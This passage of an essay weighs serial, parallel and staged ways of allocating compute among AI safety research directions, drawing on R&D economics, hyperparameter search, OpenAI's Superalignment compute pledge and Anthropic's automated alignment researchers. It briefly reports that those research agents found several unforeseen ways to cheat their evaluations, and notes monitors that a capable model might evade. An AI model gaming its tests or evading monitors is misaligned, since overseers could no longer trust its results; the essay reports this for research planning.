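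Projects under way at the same time can also learn from each other. Scherer concluded that if those exchanges are valuable enough, a plan that is too serial could be both slower and more expensive. Whether projects gain more from running together or from waiting for earlier results probably depends on the research. For example, two teams that need the same software for reading a model's internal activity can share it while they work, but a team that wants to know whether an approach is sound has to wait for the answer.

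Learning also affects the order. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with an option whose reward is highly correlated with the others, because testing it also gives information about them. He doubted that a simple rule could capture this except in elementary cases. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam 1999) later showed that the reservation-value rule remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning during the search. A group that learns in one of those ways therefore has some reason to keep using the rule as it revises its estimates.

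Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, studied product designers who know that exactly one of several candidate designs is the best. Each test costs *c*, and each round of tests adds a delay costing *d*. A test shows for certain whether a candidate is the best, so each failure raises the odds of the rest. With *N* equally likely candidates, testing one at a time costs (*N* + 1)/2 × (*c* + *d*) on average, while testing all at once costs *Nc* + *d*. Testing one at a time is cheaper than testing all at once whenever a test costs more than a round of delay, however many candidates there are. Testing a few candidates in each round can be cheaper than either.

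Drug companies moved towards parallel testing because tests became much cheaper. Loch and colleagues describe how new methods cut the cost of making and testing a compound by orders of magnitude, after which companies went from testing perhaps 5 to 10 compounds per round to hundreds or thousands. If safety experiments become much cheaper, more of them should likewise be run in parallel. When nothing is learned between tests, Loch and colleagues see an advantage in sequential testing only for a firm with constraints such as limited testing resources. A fixed compute budget is one such constraint.

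Some evidence suggests that real laboratories allocate resources partly to learn. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of scientific labs, estimates through simulations that the labs would have produced substantially less work and fewer citations if they had not explored. This supports using results to guide the next allocation. It is weaker evidence for pursuing directions one at a time, because a lab can also explore several ideas at once.

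### Finding the fatal flaw early

A direction usually has several parts, and doing those parts one at a time can save as much compute as taking directions one at a time. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers projects in which every part has to succeed, and recommends doing the parts in the order that reveals failure fastest. If the easy parts are done first and a hard part then fails, the easy work is mostly wasted. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may take a long time.

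If a part takes time *T*, succeeds with probability *p*, and is equally likely to fail at any moment during the work, its failure rate is −ln(*p*)/*T*. The researcher should start with the part that has the highest rate. Suppose part A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while part B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. A's failure rate is about 0.009 per hour and B's is about 0.22, so B should go first.

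The choice is closer in another of Steinhardt's examples, where an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a task, doing the easy task first saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, compared with 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes for doing the hard task first. But if failure can appear at any point, the hard task should go first because its failure rate per hour is slightly higher. The best order therefore depends on whether an experiment gives early signs of trouble.

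This is compatible with the advice to begin with the best odds, because the two apply to different situations. A group that needs only one direction to succeed might try the most promising one first, since a success ends the search. If every part of that direction must work, the group might begin with the part most likely to fail, since one failure ends the project.

Running a small test before a large training run can save a lot of compute. Suppose a direction works only if two steps succeed: a training run of 250 GPU-months with an 80% chance of success, and a test of 50 GPU-months with a 50% chance. The direction has a 40% chance of success in either order. If work stops after a failure, starting with the test uses 175 GPU-months on average, and starting with the training run uses 290.

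Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks this way should improve efficiency by a factor of 2 to 3, and reports that he went from little progress in more than a year to a finished project every four months. He adds that other changes also contributed, so we can't tell from his experience how much the ordering itself helped. He thinks researchers can do better still by looking for a quick check on every part before completing any of them, such as inspecting a few thousand examples before preparing a whole dataset. If such checks work for entire directions, a group can try many before it commits to one, which undermines the case for taking directions strictly one at a time.

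### Experiments with a minimum size

Small experiments help only if they reduce uncertainty. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, described an extreme case in which a project costs $100 million and its managers can't improve their initial estimates without spending all of it. They must then choose by expected value. But if spending $15 million or $20 million would remove much of the uncertainty, the problem becomes more like solving a crime, where the aim is to eliminate suspects quickly.

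A minimum size for training runs can rule out parallel work. If each direction needs a run on at least 60 GPUs, a group with 100 GPUs can run only one at a time, and giving 25 GPUs to each of four directions would produce nothing. If the minimum instead applies to the total compute each direction needs, as in the first section's example, parallel work is possible. It is still risky if the money might run out, because the group could use most of its compute and finish nothing.

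Klein thought cases approaching the extreme were rare. He based this on about fifty case studies of military projects and a few civilian ones. A preliminary model of a jet engine, costing perhaps $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study alone. By the time developers had spent a third to a half of the total cost, they could usually tell which engines would turn out well. Estimates of the completion date improved fairly steadily in seven of eight missile programmes.

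This evidence weakens the argument from minimum size, although it comes mostly from weapons development around 1960. Some AI safety work probably does need larger experiments, such as work on the methods that Anthropic believes work only on large models. But the AI agents described in the first section got results with a small model, so this isn't true of the whole field. A group should ask how small an informative experiment can be for each direction. Klein also observed that developers who were keen to learn usually found ways to learn in smaller steps.

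A small trial may also settle only some of the questions. In a comment published with Klein's paper, Scherer pointed out that a project has many unknowns and that people learn about each at a different rate. A trial on a small model might quickly show that a monitoring method takes little compute to run, without giving much idea of whether it would still work on a model capable of evading it.

### When it isn't clear whether a direction has worked

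Stopping at the first success is safe only if the group can recognise one. The harm from mistakes depends on how often a direction appears to work when it doesn't.

Suppose each of the four directions again has a 30% chance of working, but one that doesn't work has a 20% chance of looking as if it does. The group stops at the first apparent success. Each direction now has a 44% chance of passing its test (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), and only 68% of those that pass really work. The group's chance of ending with a method that works falls from 76% to 61%. Its expected compute also falls, to about 615 GPU-months, but only because it sometimes stops at a false success.

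Running all four directions in parallel doesn't solve this problem by itself. If several pass and the group can't tell them apart, choosing one at random gives the same 61% chance. To do better, the group has to compare the methods or use them together. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* lists better information for the final decision as a benefit of parallel work, and comparison is one way to get it. But a group could run all four directions one at a time and compare them at the end, so ambiguous results are mainly a reason not to stop early.

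Another remedy is a better test. Suppose a further check can identify every false success and takes 100 GPU-months, a third of what a direction takes. The group applies it to each apparent success and moves on to the next direction if the method fails the check. Its chance of ending with a working method returns to 76%, and it uses about 870 GPU-months on average, still well below the 1,200 that the parallel plan needs before any checking. So ambiguous results alone don't defeat the argument for taking directions one at a time. They do if no such check exists or the group lacks the compute to run it, which may well be the case for methods meant to control systems more capable than people.

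A developer may also decide to use a method without testing it fully. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) changes Weitzman's problem so that the searcher can take an option without inspecting it. This saves the resources needed for inspection but risks a disappointing result, and it can change both the best order and the best time to stop. A team under pressure to release a model has a similar choice, but a mistake could have much worse consequences.

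A sequential plan needs a rule for dropping a direction. Steinhardt argues that one failed experiment is weak evidence against a broad approach, because the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to implement it. He gives a failure more weight when he knows its cause, since the same cause may rule out many similar attempts. Without knowing the cause, a group may abandon a good direction or delay the others by continuing with a bad one.

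The second mistake causes more delay in series than in parallel. If the first of the four directions takes 6 months instead of 3, every later result arrives 3 months late. In the parallel plan, an inconclusive direction uses only a quarter of the GPUs. The group can limit the delay by fixing a cutoff before it starts, but a sensible cutoff is hard to choose. Klein examined a dozen programmes to develop airborne radar, and in all but two, spending after the first full-scale test was several times what it had been before. A manager who set a spending limit based on how finished the radar looked at that test would have cancelled most of the programmes.

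### When one success is not enough

In the first section, a group that wanted two successes from its four directions used about 1,110 GPU-months on average. If one success is useless without a second, the group can also stop when the first three directions fail, since two successes are no longer possible. This lowers the average to about 1,005 GPU-months.

Taking directions one at a time can save a lot of compute when all of them have to succeed. Suppose a safety technique and a method of checking it each have a 30% chance of success and need 300 GPU-months, and neither is useful alone. A group that attempts the second only if the first succeeds uses 390 GPU-months on average, compared with 600 if it works on both in parallel. The chance that both succeed is only 9% under either plan, so the group might prefer to look for another direction altogether.

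Each additional safety method may also reduce the remaining risk. Scherer found that the case for series scheduling weakens but doesn't disappear when further successes have value. The group would then run every direction under either plan, so working in series would save no compute and its only advantage would be earlier results.

Early results matter more if a safety group can use them while it continues its research. Weitzman pointed out that when a searcher can collect part of a reward before the search ends, it may be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits in the meantime. The group could, for example, start with a simple system for monitoring models already in use, even if it expects to replace that system with something better.

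## The argument for starting wide and narrowing in stages

A group can also combine the two approaches by giving many directions a small trial, dropping the weakest, and moving their compute to the rest. RAND had already concluded that the most efficient way to do research and development may be to run parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages, and Nelson wrote his 1959 memorandum to help the Air Force act on that conclusion. In his aircraft example, a prototype cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as finishing the design. But low cost alone does not justify parallel trials. Nelson thought parallel work was a good strategy when the early stages can substantially reduce uncertainty. If they can't, the group uses compute on the trials and still has to choose blindly.

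*Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* gives a reason to narrow afterwards. It considers a firm that can't afford to speed up one project while developing another in parallel. If one project is clearly ahead early on, speeding it up is likely to be worth more than keeping the option to switch, so the firm should shelve the backup. Competition leads to more parallel investment in the early stages and less in the later ones.

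### Scherer's simulations

Staging can be worthwhile even when nobody learns anything from failed trials. In his 2011 paper, Scherer simulated a situation much like early drug screening, in which a sponsor needs one success from many trials that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success. The sponsor runs the same number of trials each year, chosen to maximise expected profit, and stops after the first year that brings a success. The table shows the case in which a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, discounted at 6%. Scherer reports the planned trials, chances and times, and the other two columns are calculated from his formula.

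| Periods | Trials planned | Trials run on average | Chance of success | Expected time | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 108 | 108 | 66.2% | 1.00 years | $88,000 |
| Two | 174 | 123 | 82.6% | 1.42 years | $118,000 |
| Three | 222 | 126 | 89.3% | 1.70 years | $131,000 |
| Four | 264 | 127 | 93.0% | 1.92 years | $139,000 |

Moving from one period to two raises profit by about a third, while the third and fourth periods add much less. The sponsor with four periods plans more than twice as many trials as the sponsor with one, but runs only about 17% more on average, because an early success usually cancels the rest. A research group could therefore get most of the benefit from a single review halfway through.

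This sponsor, like the one in the first section, has no fixed budget. The model also involves no narrowing, because each period brings new trials and a failed trial gives no information about which to run next.

If earlier trials teach nothing about later ones, the cheapest schedule starts narrow and gets wider. In a 1966 paper, Scherer calculated how to spread 60 approaches over six periods when each has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance overall. The cheapest schedule was to try 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The sponsor pays for the first six whatever happens, but has only a 74% chance of paying for the next seven and an 11% chance of paying for the last 17. Trying a few approaches first saves money because an early success makes the later, larger batches unnecessary.

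This schedule costs only 3.3% less than running ten approaches in every period. It also assumes that the sponsor cares about success by the end of the sixth period and not about finishing sooner. When Scherer held the expected finishing time fixed, his numerical trials suggested that the number of approaches should fall slightly from period to period, although the difference in cost was again small. Neither result gives much reason to start wide, so the argument for doing so has to rest on what the sponsor learns from the early trials about the directions still running.

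### Successive halving

Computer scientists have studied this problem for hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training a model. Training a model to completion under every possible setting takes a lot of compute, but a partly trained model can already be scored. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed using an existing algorithm, successive halving. It divides the compute budget equally among rounds, splits each round's share equally among the surviving candidates, and drops the worse half after each round.

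With eight research directions and 24 units of compute, there are three rounds of 8 units:

| Round | Directions running | Units for each | Running total for each | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The winner and the other finalist each receive 7 units, compared with 3 under an even split. Together they use 14 of the 24 units, while the four directions eliminated first use only 4 in total.

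Directions that reach the later rounds must be able to use more compute. If the group has 100 GPUs, each direction gets 12.5 in the first round, 25 in the second and 50 in the third. If each direction saturates at 25 GPUs, half the cluster would be idle in the last round, and that round would take twice as long. A group in that position might do better to keep four directions to the end.

In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving tested 100 candidate settings for a standard classifier and reached the same low error more than ten times faster than splitting compute evenly among them. In another, with 64 candidate settings for predicting film ratings, the even split took two to eight times as long as successive halving.

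Their theory explains when to expect such gains. Each candidate's score eventually settles at a final value, but its interim score may differ from that value. Two candidates can be safely told apart once each interim score is off by less than half the gap between their final values. An even split has to keep spending compute on obviously bad candidates until it can separate the closest two, whereas successive halving drops the bad ones early. If the final values are evenly spaced and the interim error shrinks roughly in proportion to the compute spent, the budget that guarantees finding the best of *n* candidates grows roughly as 4*n* log₂ *n* for successive halving, compared with *n*² for an even split.

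For eight directions, those expressions give 96 and 64, so the guarantee favours the even split. Successive halving has the better guarantee only with more than about 20 candidates, and few safety groups have that many directions. Successive halving may still do better with eight, because the guarantee covers only the worst case. But the large speedups come from experiments with far more candidates than a research group would compare.

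### How early to cut

Someone using successive halving must decide how many candidates to start with. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization (2020)* describes how starting many candidates with small budgets can eliminate good ones too soon, while starting a few with large budgets can use a lot of compute on poor ones.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) hedges by trying several combinations of candidate count and starting budget. In its main example, each candidate can receive at most 81 units, and each round keeps the best third. It runs successive halving first with 81 candidates that start with 1 unit each, then with 27 that start with 3, 9 that start with 9, and 6 that start with 27. Finally, it gives 5 candidates the full 81 units each, so a slow starter in that group can't be cut early.

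Li and colleagues tested this on a small image-recognition network. Starting with 27 candidates worked best, ahead of both the schedule with the earliest cuts and the one with no cuts. Hyperband did nearly as well without being given the best starting number. On three harder image datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than training randomly chosen settings to completion. But the schedule with the earliest cuts, run alone, was far better than every other method on two of those datasets and nearly tied for first on the third, so running several schedules wastes compute when early scores are reliable.

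Hyperband uses about five times as much compute here as someone who already knew the right starting number. That is too much for a group with limited compute, but the group could hedge on a smaller scale. With 48 units, for example, it could run the eight-direction contest on 24 and use the other 24 to give three more directions 8 units each, without cutting any of them early.

### Breadth and depth in automated research

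The same choice now comes up for AI agents that do research. An agent can use a fixed amount of compute on many separate attempts (breadth) or on improving one attempt repeatedly (depth). Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, gave language models up to 512 calls to write programs for three geometry problems, and varied the number of rounds and the number of attempts per round. On packing 26 circles, depth did well and many splits came close to the best. On a problem about the distances between 16 points, a balance of the two was clearly better. The researchers suggest that breadth helps when a model seldom proposes the right kind of algorithm, because more attempts raise the chance that one finds it. Further rounds can then refine that algorithm.

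Xing and colleagues also ran the same fully sequential setup ten times. On two of the problems, some runs never got past a low score. They therefore kept ten runs going and used a multi-armed bandit, a rule for deciding which of several uncertain options to try next, to move calls towards the runs that scored well without abandoning the others. This raised average scores by 12.3% over the strongest existing method that maintains several groups of solutions. The models and the scoring were the same, so the gain came from how the calls were allocated.

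*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gradually narrows its search as its budget runs out. The agent chooses among plans it has already tested, with each plan's probability proportional to its average score raised to a power. The power is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, up to a maximum of 10. With two plans that score 0.6 and 0.4, the better one gets 60% of the choices at the start, 69% with half the budget left and 98% with a tenth left. Across 12 AI research tasks, the agent's average reward was 10.3% higher than that of AutoResearch, which keeps refining a single line of work, and it made about half as many attempts. Both had the same budget, but it counted the text the models processed, not GPU time, so the saving in experimental compute could be larger or smaller.

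Some evidence favours depth. *Frontier-Eng (2026)*, a benchmark of engineering tasks, compares one chain of 256 steps with 2, 4, 8 or 16 shorter chains that share the same total number of steps. The relative scores were 1.00, 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91, so splitting the steps among four chains lowered the score by only 1%. The shorter chains also divided the steps evenly and all ran to the end, whereas staged allocation would have moved steps from the weak chains to the strong ones.

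*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness (2026)* finds that no split between breadth and depth is best for every model and problem. Deeper search improves a promising line, but it can also commit too much to a weak one. A group therefore shouldn't expect one ratio to work everywhere, which is a reason to adjust the allocation as results come in.

In nearly all these experiments, a program scores each attempt, and the final score measures the same thing as the early ones. AI safety research often has neither advantage.

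### When the best direction starts slowly

Consider two directions scored out of 100. The first scores 30 after 1 unit of compute, 40 after 3 and 45 after 7. The second scores 10, 35 and 60 at the same points. The second is better, but successive halving will drop it after the first round if at least four others score more than 10. An even split doesn't help either, because the first direction is still ahead after 3 units.

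Jamieson and Talwalkar show that this problem has no general solution. Without knowing how fast the scores settle, no one can rule out a candidate as the best from an early score, however bad it looks. They also prove that successive halving can't do much worse than an even split, but this guarantee is weak for a small budget. With eight directions and 24 units, successive halving's bound on how far the chosen direction falls short of the best is six times the largest error possible after 1 unit. For an even split, the bound is twice the largest error possible after 3 units.

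How much this matters depends on how often a good direction survives the cuts. Suppose exactly one of the eight directions works, and the group can recognise it only after spending 7 units on it. An even split across all eight never reaches that point. Choosing three directions at random and giving them 8 units each has a 3 in 8 chance of including the right one. A third plan starts with four directions chosen at random, gives them 3 units each, and then gives the best two another 6 each.

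| Plan | First cut | Early scores accurate | Early scores uninformative | Good direction starts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with eight, halve twice | After 1 unit | 100% | 25% | 27% |
| Start with four, halve once | After 3 units | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Start with three, no early cut | None | 38% | 38% | 38% |

In the last column, the good direction has a 30% chance of surviving a cut made after 1 unit and a 90% chance of surviving one made after 3, which makes starting with eight the worst of the three plans. But when early scores are accurate, starting with eight is far better than the others. So if a group believes that early scores are either accurate or misleading in this way, starting with eight gives the best chance as long as the probability that they are accurate is above about 26%.

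I suspect slow starts are common in safety research. A new interpretability method may need months of software work before it can explain anything, while a team testing a simple monitor can measure its detection rate within days. Quick successes can also mislead. For example, a method that Anthropic's automated researchers developed on small models failed to carry over to a production model.

Safety directions, unlike hyperparameter settings, also rarely share a score. Someone tuning a model can compare every setting by its error on the same test data. But a monitor's detection rate and an interpretability tool's accuracy in explaining a model are not on the same scale, so a group that ranks the two has to judge how much each would reduce the risk. Successive halving is therefore easier to apply within a direction, for example among eight monitor designs, than between directions.

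### Theoretical work

Theoretical work is the hardest to judge early. Half a proof that a training method is safe isn't worth half as much as the whole, and the missing step may take a day or turn out to be false. *From Search to Research (2026)*, a study of AI agents that look for patterns useful to investors, suggests that its findings about adding search should carry over to tasks with informative feedback, work that can be revised in small steps, and an independent final test, but that the best use of compute may differ where evaluation is ambiguous or feedback is slow. Theoretical safety research often has both problems.

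A tournament of arguments could replace scores. One researcher makes a proposal, another tries to break it, and a judge decides who did better. The strongest proposals go on to the next round. This could find fatal flaws using little compute, but it might favour ideas that are easy to defend over ideas that are correct. It also needs judges with good intuitions about what will work, and in a young field, few people have followed enough research directions to the end to have tested their intuitions.

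A group short on compute, though, doesn't need to include theory in the contest, because theory uses so few GPUs. It makes more sense to rank only the directions that compete for the cluster and to decide separately how much staff time theory should get.

### Protecting slow starters

A group can guarantee every direction a minimum budget before it compares them. *From Language Models to Control Policies (2026)* gives some evidence on how large that minimum should be in automated search. Runs of 10 or 20 iterations came close to the best allocation the study could identify in hindsight. Runs of a single iteration fell clearly behind as the total budget grew, and runs of 30 iterations also did worse. A run needed enough iterations to reach a reasonable solution, after which further iterations added little.

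For research directions, the minimum has to cover both preparation and the first informative experiment. If each of the eight directions above needs 1 unit of preparation, a first round of 1 unit produces no results. Guaranteeing each direction 2 units would use 16 of the 24, leaving enough to take only one direction to 7. A protected minimum therefore usually means starting fewer directions. Similarly, Li and colleagues suggest limiting the number of starting candidates or making the smallest trial larger when the overhead of loading and testing many models for very short trials is too high. But for problems with long training times and many settings to search, they still advise starting with many candidates and cutting early, because a group could not fully train enough candidates to find a good one.

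Another remedy is to time each direction's first cut according to the total compute it is likely to need. If Klein's jet engines are a guide, a direction should be judged after it has used a third to a half of that compute. For a direction that needs 7 units, that would be after about 2.3 to 3.5 units, so the table's cut after 3 units is more plausible than its cut after 1. A direction that needs 20 units would face its first cut after about 7 to 10.

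This gives researchers a reason to call their own direction a slow starter. The group can limit the problem by asking for milestones in advance, such as a working tool after 2 units and a first result on a real model after 4. A slow direction with a low score can then still be on schedule, and the group has grounds to drop one that keeps missing its milestones.

Cuts also do less harm if they can be reversed. Yu and colleagues store every plan with its results, so their agent can return to an earlier line of work when the preferred one does poorly. A research group can similarly keep the code and notes from directions it drops, but it also needs to reserve some compute in case the remaining directions fail.

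*Fork-and-Flush (2026)* tests a schedule that widens again after narrowing. Four agents start from scratch, and the one with the best score becomes the leader. After 33% and 66% of the budget has been used, several new branches each get about 6% of the total, and the best of them becomes the new leader. This gives the search two more chances to leave a poor approach. The schedule doesn't bring back good ideas that lost in the first round, so it would make sense to let some dropped research directions compete again in later rounds.

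## Which resource is scarce: compute, researchers or calendar time

The schedules in the earlier sections divide a fixed number of GPUs, so they assume that compute is the scarce resource. But some groups have idle GPUs because nobody is free to design the next experiment. Others work on problems that take years of thought however many people and GPUs they add. The best schedule depends on whether compute, researchers or calendar time is holding up the work.

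When compute is scarce, a group should run one direction at a time, as the first section found, and add another only when the current one reaches its saturation level. When specialists are scarce, it usually does better to keep each of them on one direction. In an invented example, a group has four directions and one specialist in each. Each direction would take its specialist 12 months alone and has a 30% chance of working. The other researchers would each work on it at a quarter of the specialist's speed. If all four work together on one direction at a time, they progress 1.75 times as fast as its specialist would alone and finish a direction about every 6.9 months. By month 12 they have finished one and have a 30% chance of a success. If each stays with their own direction, they finish all four by then and have a 76% chance of at least one success. Working together shortens the expected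 wait only if the other researchers work at more than about 51% of the specialist's speed.

Scarce calendar time changes the order in which a group should start its research directions. Serial time is the calendar time a piece of research needs no matter how many people or GPUs a group adds. Suppose a group has 10 years and three directions that need 1, 2 and 8 years of serial time. If it works on them one at a time, shortest first, as it should when compute is the only limit, it starts the eight-year direction after 3 years and finishes it in year 11, which is too late. If it starts the eight-year direction now and runs the others alongside it, it finishes all three in 8 years.

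A single group can have too few GPUs for interpretability, too few people for AI control and too little time for theory. In that case, it makes sense to pursue the research directions that need the cluster one after another and to start the theoretical work immediately.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

The best-documented shortage of compute for safety research happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

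Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never got the promised compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it received far less, through the regular compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra GPUs between budget meetings, executives routinely refused. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had about 25 members.

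In an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, four people who worked on or closely with the team say it got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post by thezvi. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation gives the same figure. A researcher on the team adds that most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

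The pledge was vague enough that people could dispute what would have fulfilled it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The reported 1% to 2% would fit the last reading, though the team no longer existed long before a fourth year. The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute had doubled every year after that, the same number of chips would have fallen from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI later said it continued to uphold the commitment, while critics replied that the announcement had plainly promised the compute to the Superalignment team.

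Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have contributed to both investigations. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But they agreed that the team never came close to 20%, and Leike complained publicly.

The speed of a team's chips matters as well as their number. A team with older, slower chips can sometimes compensate by using more of them, but if each step of an experiment has to wait for the one before, the experiment will take longer.

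The choice of schedule also depends on whether executives can cut the budget every quarter. Suppose that in the first section's Case A, where each of four directions can use the whole cluster, the group has a 10% chance each quarter of permanently losing its compute before that quarter's results arrive. Running the directions in series then gives a 61% chance of a success, compared with 50% in parallel, because the series plan can produce some results before the compute is lost. A group that can't rely on its compute has good reason to choose work that produces results early.

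Safety research can also lose compute to other safety work. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The figure resembles the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. This compute is used to monitor the models as they run, so an interpretability team can't use it for experiments.

### How much compute an idea needs

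Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has since argued that a research company can manage with much less compute than its largest rivals have. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than some competitors, when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. But he said that much of those competitors' compute goes to inference (running finished models for customers) and that much of their research goes into product features. By his account, the difference in what is left for research is much smaller than the difference in funding.

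He also pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI needed few GPUs. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used two. Each experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64. He thought 64 GPUs from 2017 might equal about two current ones.

Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that such companies divide their research among many more lines of work, which fragments their compute. This supports concentration only if rivals divide their budgets among enough lines. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on a single line of work, a rival spending $5.5 billion would have to split its budget equally among at least six lines before each got less than $1 billion.

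Patel's other objection was that people adopted the transformer widely only after testing it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A company with 50 ideas and little compute might therefore have the right one without being able to tell. The historical examples are also all successes, and nobody can list the good ideas that failed because a small experiment made them look useless. Sutskever also has an interest in the conclusion, because he has to persuade investors that SSI can compete. His evidence supports the view that a group can often find an idea with little compute, but it is weaker evidence that the group can confirm one with little compute.

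Whether compute is scarce for a university group depends very much on its research direction. DIGIT put the cloud credits for the UK's Alignment Project at up to £5 million, or about £83,000 for each of its 60 projects if they shared the credits equally. That would pay for roughly six experiments like the one with AI agents described in the first section, which cost about $18,000. It would make almost no difference to a project that had to train a large model from scratch. A group that can answer its question on a 4-billion-parameter model may run out of researchers before it runs out of compute.

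*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed. Taking extra safety compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time as well as more compute.

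In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. This comes within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slows capability research, so in his model extra time adds little once safety has more compute. The percentages depend on very uncertain assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk. The comparison would probably also change if some essential safety work required a long sequence of steps that extra compute couldn't shorten.

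### When people are the limit

Anthropic's alignment researchers describe a different shortage than OpenAI's former team did. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, and that there are far more exciting directions than people to work on them. When researchers work on well-specified problems, they have less time for vaguer and riskier work that needs human judgement more.

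Both accounts can be true because the teams have different employers. A company that trains large models has a lot of compute, so whether its safety researchers feel short of GPUs depends on how much its executives allocate to them. Wen and colleagues also had a reason to stress the shortage of people, since they were introducing a system meant to relieve it.

Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of its capabilities engineers had already moved to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were moving. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and how well they can look inside it.

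Adding people to a team doesn't increase its output proportionally. In the example at the start of this section, the three colleagues together added only 75% to the specialist's speed. One researcher with experience of academia has guessed that two competent people interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a new problem similarly and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. If that guess is even roughly right, merging several small teams would gain little. Engineers may be easier to move than theorists, since the software skills needed to train a model are also useful for testing one.

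### Whether automation makes compute scarce again

Wen and colleagues want to turn compute into research by using automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results. Their agents cost about $22 an hour, including compute. Running one all year would cost about $193,000, comparable to a skilled engineer's salary, but a company can start a thousand agents far more easily than it can hire a thousand people.

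This would make compute the main limit if agents could do the whole job. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move first to designing evaluations on which agents can work to raise their scores without exploiting flaws in the tests. Their agents found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Suppose a researcher needs four weeks to design one good evaluation, and agents then use $18,000 of compute working on it. Ten researchers could design 130 evaluations a year, which would require about $2.3 million of compute. A large AI company could easily pay that, so researchers would remain the limit. A university group with $200,000 could afford only 11 of these projects, fewer than one researcher could design in a year, so compute would be its limit. If the work needed larger models and each project cost a hundred times as much, the ten researchers could use $234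 million of compute a year, and compute might be scarce even at a large company.

Automation would therefore revive the case for sequential or staged work, though sooner for some groups than for others. The change would come first where agents are expensive to run and their results are easy to score. Where results are hard to score, experts still have to judge them, and those experts are as scarce as before. Even then, Wen and colleagues say they need far less time to understand and check the agents' solutions than to propose their own. They also suggest asking agents how well a research direction would do with a given number of GPU-hours. A group could use the answers to schedule its work, provided the score the agents improve is a good guide to safety.

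Adding agents can't remove every delay. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of AARs could in principle compress months of human research into hours. A thousand agents would match the original experiment's 800 hours of work in 48 minutes. But one training run in that experiment could take nearly two hours, so some agents wouldn't have finished their first attempt, let alone used its result to design another.

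### The case that calendar time is scarcest

A widely discussed argument from 2022 treats this kind of delay as the central problem of AI safety. In its toy model, making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Of the 1,000 person-years, 900 split into five-year chunks that can run in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. A less optimistic version needs 1,800 people working for ten years, because only 10% of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks that each take 25 years, and adding people can't shorten them.

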